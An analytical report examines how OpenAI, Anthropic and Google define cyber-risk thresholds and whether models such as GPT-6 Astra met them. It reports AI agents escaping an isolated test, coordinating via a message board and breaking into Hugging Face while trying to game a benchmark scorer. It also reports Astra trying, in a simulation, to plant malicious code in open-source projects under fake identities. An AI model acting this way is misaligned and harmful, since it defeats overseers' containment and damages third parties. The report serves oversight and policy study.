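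Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero, because the baseline has changed and every security scanner now detects it.

A moving baseline makes sense for jailbreaks, because the company has to decide how urgently to fix each one. It would be risky for a capability threshold, where small gains over successive models can add up to a large one. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but gets harder to use over time, because researchers have to guess how well attackers would do today if generative AI had never existed.

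Developers sometimes use "uplift" for comparisons that don't involve people. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a 7.5% "performance uplift" on hacking exercises, meaning an improvement over an older Amazon model, Nova 1.0 Pro. The figure does not measure how much better an attacker would do with either model than with neither.

### The cost of each stage of an attack

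Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to estimate uplift without a trial by finding which parts of an attack cost the most and testing whether a model can do them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) divided attacks into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final theft or damage. They asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take an average Google security specialist to repeat 13 damaging past attacks, including WannaCry and Stuxnet, without AI. The experts estimated days of labour and direct expenses for each phase, and the researchers converted the labour into money at a salary of $500,000 a year.

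A phase counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Weaponization, which means preparing the malicious code, was the most expensive phase. It accounted for about 36% of the cost on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks.

The table uses these averages to show how much help would cut the cost tenfold, which was Google's threshold at the time. It assumes a model that makes the most expensive phases free, one after another.

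| Phases the model makes free | Share of cost removed | Reduction in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 1.6-fold |
| Also reconnaissance | 55% | 2.2-fold |
| Also actions on objectives (the theft or damage itself) | 73% | 3.7-fold |
| Also exploitation | 83% | 5.7-fold |
| Also delivery | 91% | More than 10-fold |

For an attack with these average costs, even a model that wrote exploits perfectly would fall far short of the old threshold. To reach it, a model would have to take over five of the seven phases completely. Critics could dispute the inputs, but people who agreed on them would reach the same answer about whether a model met the threshold.

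The inputs are not robust, though. The average cost of the "actions on objectives" stage is $525,000, but it falls to $16,500 if one attack, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, is excluded. A single expert made the initial estimate for six of the 13 attacks, although a second gave feedback. Rodriguez and colleagues call such estimates subjective. Converting everything into money also obscures scarcity, since a criminal gang may be unable to hire someone who can find zero-days at any price it can afford.

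The researchers then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges chosen to match the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at tasks such as avoiding detection but only about 6% of the time at exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". That seems right given such weak results, but "breakthrough" is another undefined word, and the conclusion doesn't include an estimate of how much the model would cut the cost of an attack. The model could run only 30 commands per challenge, so the test may understate its ability.

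### What experts can settle

Developers regularly cite experts when they announce their verdicts. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and "determined" that neither model reached High. Irregular judged that GPT-5 "falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool". For Astra, OpenAI cited "expert-led assessments" against a hardened browser and operating system. Its announcement describes the exploits Astra produced, but not who the experts were or how much they helped the model.

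Experts are often the best people to ask about a model's cyber capabilities. A scoring program can check whether a model has retrieved a hidden string, but it may take a specialist to notice that an impressive exploit would fail outside the laboratory. A specialist can also estimate how long the exploit would have taken a skilled team, for example six weeks. Other specialists can repeat that estimate, and a trial could prove it wrong.

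When experts decide whether uplift is "sufficient", they are judging how much risk is acceptable. Twenty years of breaking into networks may help someone predict the damage from a model, but it gives them no special authority on how much added damage should trigger safeguards. Unless the experts or the developer disclose how much they considered sufficient, a reader can't tell whether a critic who disagrees is relying on different facts or accepts a different level of risk.

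Murray and colleagues, whose nine experts disagreed widely about the effects of AI on ransomware, show how much a developer could disclose. They began with an estimate of the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They named the two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, whose scores they used as evidence of uplift, and had the experts give a range around each estimate. A reader who distrusts the result can therefore trace it to a particular estimate and change that estimate. When a developer says only that an advisory group "determined" something, a reader can look at the published test scores but can't see whether the group was divided or what would have changed its mind.

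RAND's trial partly tests two of OpenAI's ratings, because its participants used o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI had placed below High for cyber. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, which is consistent with those ratings. But the trial was too small to rule out a fairly large benefit to novices, and OpenAI's definition of High doesn't specify whether helping novices is enough.

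## Vulnerabilities found in real software and break-ins during tests

OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns "real-world" systems, which benchmarks and uplift trials only imitate. Two kinds of evidence from 2026 fit that wording more closely. Anthropic had a model look for unknown flaws in software people use every day, and models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into systems outside the tests.

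### What Claude Mythos Preview found

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser if a user asks it to.

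The researchers typically gave the model a program with its source code and a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw, then left it to work. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training made similar requests in the evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The model got much further with some programs than with others.

| Program | What the model produced | New flaws combined | Human help after the first request |
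|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A way to crash machines remotely | Two | None |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | A crash, but no working exploit | One | None |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | Full control of a server from anywhere on the internet | One | None |
| Linux | Full control for someone who already had an ordinary account | Two to four | None |
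| Web browsers | Exploits for every major browser | Up to four | None at first, but researchers then helped make some exploits more severe |
| A virtual machine monitor, which keeps cloud customers' systems apart | Memory corruption, but no working exploit | One | None |

The model also found flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger from another machine. Even after several thousand scans, it could not turn any of them into a working exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence.

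Anthropic's May 2025 policy gave the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as an example of the cyber capability Anthropic was watching for. The Linux results fit that example on any reasonable reading, since the model found unknown flaws and combined them to take over the machine. The FreeBSD exploit was arguably more dangerous because it worked against a stranger's server, but it used only one flaw, so it was not a chain. The browser exploits seem to fit too, but outsiders could not check them in April because Anthropic was withholding the details until the browsers' developers had fixed the flaws.

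Most of the other findings were also unconfirmed. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from these results that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws, but developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. For some of the unpublished reports, Anthropic released a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the document, and promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the software's developer. A fingerprint can prove that Anthropic already had a report in April, but not that the flaw is serious.

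Carlini and colleagues write that they tested every exploit on a "fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". In FreeBSD, however, the defences that normally block this kind of exploit happened not to cover the part of the system with the flaw. That gap doesn't by itself mean the target wasn't hardened, because if a hardened target had to stop the exploit used against it, no model could ever break into one.

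Mythos Preview comes close to meeting the first half of OpenAI's Critical definition, which requires zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. The definition doesn't require success against every system, so the human help with some browser exploits and the failure to attack Linux remotely are not very strong reasons to deny that the model qualifies.

### Why Anthropic limited the release

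Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could start fixing important software before other models caught up. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, call the model's skill at writing exploits one of the main reasons for limiting access. They were most worried that it could take an attack from a flaw to a complete exploit chain.

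Anthropic expects such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools that search for flaws automatically did. It is less confident about the short term, when attackers might gain more if developers release their models carelessly.

No threshold required Anthropic to hold the model back, but the ability that worried the company was close to the one it had described in 2025. A binding threshold that used the 2025 wording would probably have led to the same decision, even though that wording was vague.

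### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing many agents, which are copies of a model that use tools to work through a task, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the agents' full ability.

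OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these restrictions. They left messages for one another in a shared software service, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 11, two days after OpenAI published its High rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

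METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials for other internal services. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

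Nobody had told the agents to do any of this. METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check their method.

METR's investigators, two of its own staff and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, with a lot of help from AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their work strongly supports OpenAI's statement that no human directed the attack. It is less useful for judging how hard the attack was, because the investigation did not cover the extent of the security compromise.

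### How well defended Hugging Face was

OpenAI's technical report concludes that groups of agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" (production environments are the systems that run a company's live service). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) partly supports this. The company's automated monitoring detected the intrusion, and its security staff stopped it with the help of their own AI tools.

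Other details suggest weaker defences. The agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards improved its alarms so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also tightened the controls on its clusters. By a demanding standard, Hugging Face may have been a borderline case of a hardened target.

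Even so, Hugging Face had active defenders, which OpenAI's simulated networks lacked, and the agents gained administrator-level access before the defenders removed them. In its first statement about the break-in, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that abilities seen in simulations "do apply in real-world settings".

### The attack and the Critical definition

The first half of the Critical definition requires a model to work without human help and to exploit many critical systems. The agents had no human help, and OpenAI's security staff had even closed some of their earlier routes only days before. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents also used at least three previously unknown flaws.

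However, the attack used unknown flaws in two systems: Hugging Face's platform and Artifactory, a commercial product that supplied software packages inside OpenAI's test environment. The 41 servers should not be counted as separate systems, because they all did the same job and had the same weakness. It is also doubtful that Hugging Face is "critical" in the way a power grid is. The attack therefore meets the first half only on a very loose reading.

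The attack better fits the second half, which describes a novel strategy carried out against hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The agents chose Hugging Face themselves, planned the attack and got from an isolated test machine to another company's private data. OpenAI had asked them only to solve the benchmark's exercises.

The remaining term is "novel". The agents used several new zero-days and improvised a way to send orders to Hugging Face's servers, which match the two examples of novelty in OpenAI's framework. On July 21, OpenAI wrote that models could now find and exploit "novel attack paths". Its technical report, however, compares the agents to ordinary coordinated attackers and adds that such groups "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". If a strategy is novel only when no attacker has tried anything like it, the break-in probably doesn't qualify.

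The facts don't require a verdict of Critical, but OpenAI's own wording makes that verdict awkward to reject. Its accounts of the incident called the kind of environment the agents attacked "hardened" and their routes "novel", and stressed that no human had directed the agents. OpenAI could reply that a novel path doesn't amount to a novel strategy, or that its security staff didn't write "hardened" with the framework in mind. Either reply would require it to explain how the framework uses these words differently.

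The definition also refers to "a model", which a developer might argue covers only the ability of a single agent. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and METR found that they achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. The number of agents is still a poor reason to disregard the result, because a criminal who can run one copy of a model can usually pay to run more, and OpenAI aims to measure the full ability an attacker could get from the model.

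### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High

The case for Critical is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the group, because a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the work. Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's investigators, estimates in a summary of the investigation that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

According to OpenAI's technical report, one Sol agent reproduced an exploit that the research model's agents had already used and ran code on another of Hugging Face's servers, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get further. Other Sol agents used credentials they had found, or that other agents had shared, to read small amounts of private data.

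Sol's part in the break-in doesn't contradict its rating, because reproducing an exploit is easier than finding the flaw. Sol might still have been able to find a way in by itself, but it had little need to once another agent had shared one. Irregular's tests, in which Sol found serious zero-days in widely used products, are better evidence of what Sol can do alone.

Critics did not have this breakdown when they first called for a Critical rating. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Four days later, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several people who thought the threshold had probably been crossed. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project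 thought a plain reading supported Critical, but conceded that "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. He suggested the phrase might require a more serious exploit, such as one that takes control of an operating system's core.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. On July 28 it promised to take its findings to its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the Preparedness Framework after completing its review.

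Before that review was finished, OpenAI rated an updated version of Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document of August 6, places it below Critical because its "measured capabilities" were similar to those of the July version, which OpenAI had also rated below Critical. The comparison is fair, but it assumes that the July rating was right. The same document also shows how much measured capabilities can depend on the test. The updated Sol passed 10 of 12 scenarios on OpenAI's simulated networks, while the older GPT-5.5 had passed 12 of 13.

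A day later, OpenAI repeated that Sol was High and not Critical. Its account of the incident on August 26 left that rating unchanged and gave no rating for the research model. Sol's minor role would have been a good reason to keep its rating, but OpenAI did not cite it.

The research model's rating matters even though OpenAI never planned to sell it, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development too. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model, which is roughly what a Critical rating could have required. But if the model was already Critical when OpenAI trained it in May and June, it should have had those safeguards before the break-in.

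### Break-ins by other companies' models

Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so these breaches could not contradict a judgment about whether a model had reached one.

Google's threshold depends on expected harm, so Google could accept that a Gemini model had broken into a company and still maintain that the model was below the critical capability level. If the model took nothing important, the damage would be small, and Google would have to estimate how much harm criminals might do with the same ability.

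### What a single success can prove

A real break-in shows that a model can succeed at something at least once, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would perform against a typical target. The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it might hold useful information, and they got in through a weakness they found. People will hear about the attempts that succeed. Suppose a model can break into only 2% of well-defended companies. If it tries 100 of them, it still has an 87% chance of getting into at least one.

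Anthropic's researchers also chose their targets selectively, concentrating on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because these are easy to verify and the team knew them well. The exploits they could describe in April were among the simplest, because most of the others used flaws that developers had not yet fixed. The published examples are therefore probably less impressive than the full set. News of break-ins, by contrast, tends to make models look more reliable than they are.

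OpenAI acknowledges that the agents also made unsuccessful attempts, but without a full count, nobody can calculate a success rate. Successes can also be overlooked. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling a related security incident in July did not understand what this meant. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI* reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. A complete log would help outsiders judge whether a break-in was a chance event.

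Even careful records leave the success rate very uncertain when successes are rare. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about 1,000 times, for just under $20,000 in total, and one run found the worst flaw. If no other run found it, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. At $20 a run, finding the flaw again would cost about $800,000 on average at the low end of that range and $3,600 at the high end.

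Repeated trials are more informative. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Chance can't explain a difference that large. But Firefox's developers had already fixed these flaws, so the experiment measured how well the model writes exploits, not whether it can find zero-days.

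The importance of reliability depends on what "can" means in the definition. If one success is enough, a single well-documented break-in could show that a verdict of "not reached" is wrong. When OpenAI kept GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, it argued that the model has to succeed regularly. Under that reading, one break-in, however impressive, would not be enough to show that a model had reached the threshold.

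## How OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cyber, although the evidence it published falls short of the definition on a strict reading. Loosely worded thresholds give a developer room to keep saying that its models haven't reached them, and OpenAI had some room to do so here.

### From doubt to verdict

OpenAI first wrote on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It based this on expert assessments and on tests from the previous few days, but gave no scores. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, with a system that reads the model's reasoning and alerts security staff to risky actions.

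On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had gathered more evidence and now believed that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that describes the tests in more detail. OpenAI did not date the individual tests, so readers can't tell which result convinced it.

### Tests on known flaws

ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, but no working exploit. The benchmark measures progress in 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. A model that reaches the last step in any of five attempts gets full marks for that flaw. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning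 setting, so it took control of V8 at least once for every flaw. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score as 78.5%.

Some of Astra's success may have come from memory. In one task, it couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used that instead. OpenAI reported this and warned that old flaws in the training data may have inflated the score.

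ExploitGym is stricter and tests models on 869 known software flaws, of which 502 are in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to run its own code on a separate machine to retrieve a flag. Partial progress earns no credit, and an AI judge rejects any solution that uses a different flaw from the intended one. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges and Sol on 30.3%.

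To reduce the effect of memory, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. At launch, OpenAI reported a success rate of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. An appendix that it added to the system card on September 22 gives 31.5% for Astra. Both Astra figures are far above Sol's, but far below the 100% Astra scored on the older flaws. Memory could explain much of that drop, but the newer flaws may simply be harder, and the two scores aren't calculated the same way, since ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress.

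During this test, Astra also discovered two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits. These discoveries come closer to the Critical definition than the benchmark scores do, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a flaw that somebody else has found.

OpenAI used another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, to test how well the models find flaws. It contains 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, another engine that runs the code in web pages. Astra scored 85.4% and Sol 79.1%, a much smaller difference than on the recent V8 flaws. Astra therefore seems to outperform Sol more at turning flaws into working exploits than at finding them.

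Sandbox Bench, an internal test, combines both skills. It has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses to run code, read files and control outgoing network traffic. All but one of the flaws in these challenges were zero-days. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved one. However, OpenAI notes that further layers of protection surround this software in its own systems. Breaking the software is therefore not the same as breaking into a hardened system.

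### The browser and the operating system

The strongest evidence came from attacks on widely used products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser's source code, standard research tools and a goal, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from suggesting ideas or steering the research.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working chain of exploits. If someone opened a prepared file in the browser, the chain broke out of the sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the chain to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

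In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

Astra had produced a complete exploit chain, which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to do in VulnLMP. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI retired that test before the Astra report and published no result for Sol under the new conditions, and Sol might have got further with 64 helpers. But OpenAI had been looking for a complete chain since April, so it's hard to argue that it invented the criterion to suit Astra.

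OpenAI says its experts supervised "several" of these long tests but describes only the two successes, so Astra's success rate against hardened software is unknown.

Irregular also tested Astra, with less dramatic results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, which involved real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, and one flaw let anybody read and change data in a widely used database service without logging in. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

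Irregular's finding and OpenAI's don't necessarily conflict. The two companies may have tested different products, set them up differently, or meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI is withholding the names and settings of its targets until their makers can fix the flaws, which protects users but prevents outsiders from finding out which explanation is right.

### How the evidence fits the definition

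OpenAI did not say which half of the Critical definition Astra had met. Its one-sentence summary on September 1 follows the first half, about zero-day exploits, and leaves out the second, about novel attack strategies. The table compares the first half's original wording with that summary and the published evidence.

| Original definition | Summary of September 1 | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
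| "Functional zero-day exploits" | "Previously unknown security flaws" and "ways to exploit them" | Working exploits for a browser and an operating system |
| "Of all severity levels" | | Full control of a computer, but no severity grades |
| "Many" | "Many" | Two products that OpenAI calls hardened, and a larger number of other targets |
| "Hardened" | "Well-protected" | The browser's official release and a hardened version of the operating system |
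| "Real-world critical systems" | "Systems" | "Widely deployed" software |
| "Without human intervention" | "Without a person guiding each step" | One goal for each target and a follow-up request for the browser |

The evidence is weakest on the word "many". OpenAI's launch announcement refers to "hardened browsers" and "hardened operating-systems", but the system card describes successful attacks on only one of each. If "many" means at least five fully hardened products, the published evidence doesn't show that Astra reached the threshold. If less hardened targets also count, the 86 solved challenges from Irregular and the ten from Sandbox Bench could easily be enough.

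The evidence on severity is stronger, because a browser flaw that lets an attacker take over the computer is about as serious as browser flaws get. The lack of published exploits for minor flaws matters only on the most literal reading of "all severity levels".

The experts' request that Astra adapt the browser exploit doesn't seem to count as intervention, because it gave Astra a corrected target without hinting at how to attack it. A strict reader might disagree, but that objection doesn't apply to the operating system, where OpenAI reports no second request.

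The summary is looser than the definition on almost every point. A model that exploited minor flaws in many well-protected but unimportant programs, with a person guiding half the steps, would fit the summary but clearly fall short of the original threshold. OpenAI printed the full definition further down the same page, so it didn't hide the difference. On September 3 it changed "ways to exploit them" in the summary to "new ways to exploit them", which suggests a novelty requirement that belongs to the other half of the definition.

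OpenAI might have reached the same verdict more easily through that other half, because it doesn't require "many" systems or "critical" ones. Astra's work on the browser and the operating system comes close to meeting it on the looser reading of "novel", under which one new zero-day is enough. The remaining doubt is whether taking over one machine in a laboratory is an "end-to-end" cyberattack, since a real attacker would usually go on to steal data or spread through a network.

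Irregular tested some of those later stages separately. Astra completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. It solved every exercise on attacking networks but only about half of those on avoiding detection. These results do not show that its strategies were novel.

To test Astra's behaviour rather than its skill, the UK AI Security Institute gave it hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra decided on its own to try to slip malicious code into outside open-source projects, using fake identities and harmless contributions to win the developers' trust. It did something of this kind in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Other AI models simulated every response, so the test shows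 that Astra can plan such an attack but not that the attack would work.

Socket, a software security company, criticizes OpenAI in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* for leaving such findings out of its launch announcement. Socket regards Astra's hacking skills as far superior to Sol's and points out that "Critical" is a rating under OpenAI's own framework. It argues that OpenAI made the model look better behaved than the independent tests suggest, which is a separate issue from whether the rating is right. Irregular's results are the best outside evidence both for and against the rating. Astra's 86 successes against real products support it, but the lack of any against fully hardened products counts against it.

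### The order to halt development

Once a model reaches Critical, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework doesn't contain such a standard. The detailed security practices in its appendix and its example safeguards against misuse and misalignment are for High models.

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its systems. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra. On August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, it restarted the large run it had paused. Some smaller experiments were still on hold four days later, when it announced that Astra was Critical.

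OpenAI said that day that Critical requires "stronger safeguards during development and before release", but did not mention the duty to halt. To argue that it complied, OpenAI has to rely on the order of events. If the duty to halt begins when OpenAI announces that a model is Critical, the new requirements already existed by then, so there was nothing left to halt.

The duty to halt might also begin when a model has the capability, whether or not OpenAI has recognized it. In that case, Astra may already have been Critical in August, while OpenAI was still doing some of the work. The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical as well as for those that have reached it. But it requires a halt only when a model reaches the threshold, and OpenAI's position in August was that it didn't know whether Astra had.

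"Specified" is also an easy condition to meet. OpenAI only has to decide what the safeguards should be, and the clause doesn't require it to publish them. OpenAI lists many of its protections for Astra, including encryption of the model's weights, monitoring that can alert people to stop a task, and behavioural tests the model must pass before employees can use it. The full Safeguards Report remains internal because some details could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore see many of the protections, but can't compare them with a written Critical standard.

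### What the verdict cost

Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed Astra and now monitors the model's use of tools in most of its products for signs of misalignment, which it says takes significant computing power. It also ran an automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards, one part of which took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

Astra's standard safeguards block customers from using some of the model's abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with these safeguards completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check how serious a flaw is. It completed 92% with the access that OpenAI gives to approved defenders.

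The timing made the verdict easier to give, though. OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so it never had to call a model Critical while admitting that the model wasn't safe to release. The case shows that a developer can decide its model meets a loosely worded threshold even when that means losing money and several weeks, but not that it would do so if the decision would keep its best model off the market.

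A high rating can also help to sell a model. In its launch announcement, OpenAI mentions Astra's perfect ExploitBench score in the second paragraph, next to its results in mathematics. OpenAI therefore had a possible benefit to consider as well as the drawbacks, though that doesn't make its rating insincere.

### Why Astra and not GPT-5.6 Sol

The table also includes GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released on September 22 and placed below Critical. Astra did better than Sol on every cyber test for which OpenAI published scores for both models.

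| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 81.7% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 22.1% | 42.4% |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | 5.5% | 5.5% | 39.0% or 31.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| OpenAI's verdict | Below Critical | Below Critical | Critical |

The order of the verdicts is reasonable given these scores. But OpenAI did not publish the score a model needs on any of these tests to be rated Critical. On ExploitGym, a pass mark of 35% would have made only Astra Critical, a mark of 25% would have included GPT-5.6 Sol, and a mark of 50% would have excluded all three models.

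OpenAI was more definite about biology in the same system card. It set a provisional cutoff for each of the four tests it now uses to look for Critical capability. In one test, a model predicts how well altered virus shells will package their contents. The cutoff is a correlation of 0.600 between the predictions and the laboratory results, and Astra scored 0.528. The cutoff may be too high or too low, but readers can see how close Astra came and will notice if OpenAI changes it.

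OpenAI instead based GPT-6 Sol's cyber rating on a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model performed about as well, with no clear improvement, and the Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating below Critical on the "totality of the evidence". Any error in the July verdict would carry over to this rating, as it would to the August rating of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol.

The three verdicts narrow the definition of Critical. Any reading consistent with all of them must put the threshold above the two Sol models and no higher than Astra, so a later model that can do everything Astra can is also Critical. A model between Sol and Astra could still be classified either way, and the gap is wide, running from 5.5% to more than 30% on the recent V8 flaws.

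OpenAI's next ratings fit this precedent. According to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyber in November. It released them to paying customers with wider monitoring and tighter filters on dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Sol as an efficient model "for everyday work", and it costs developers a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. About three months after OpenAI paused work on Astra because the model might be Critical, the rating applied to a model that many OpenAI employees use by default.

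## The case for open wording, and definitions that a test could settle

OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having published a score that would count as Critical. Some of developers' reasons for leaving such scores out of their frameworks are good. But METR and several other companies have written definitions that are closer to being testable.

### Why developers leave the wording open

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required itself to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. According to the changelog in its current policy, predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also dropped a sixfold safety buffer because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be.

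In an early threshold, Anthropic planned stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. It later decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't call for them, and made it a trigger for further testing instead. If Anthropic had kept the original rule, it would have had to add safeguards that it no longer thought necessary.

In July 2026 the company still wrote that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledged the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is.

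Anthropic's experience with biology shows how hard the judgment can be. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution.

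This is good evidence that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure, but weaker evidence that the wording should stay open. Anthropic's biology threshold depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic training. A better trial could measure how much a model helps them, but not whether that much help is significant. Anthropic had also hoped to use the thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that ambiguity and its own uncertainty left it with a weak case.

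Google DeepMind similarly says it relies on subjective judgment because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Cyber defences also change. Google recommends less security for models at its cyber threshold than for models that substantially speed up AI research, partly because automated defences and society could adapt if somebody stole a cyber model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows that a threshold written around one known flaw would soon be useless.

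However, an exact definition can account for improvements in defences. It could require a model to break into a browser that is fully updated on the day of the test, so the target would get harder as browsers became more secure, without any change to the definition.

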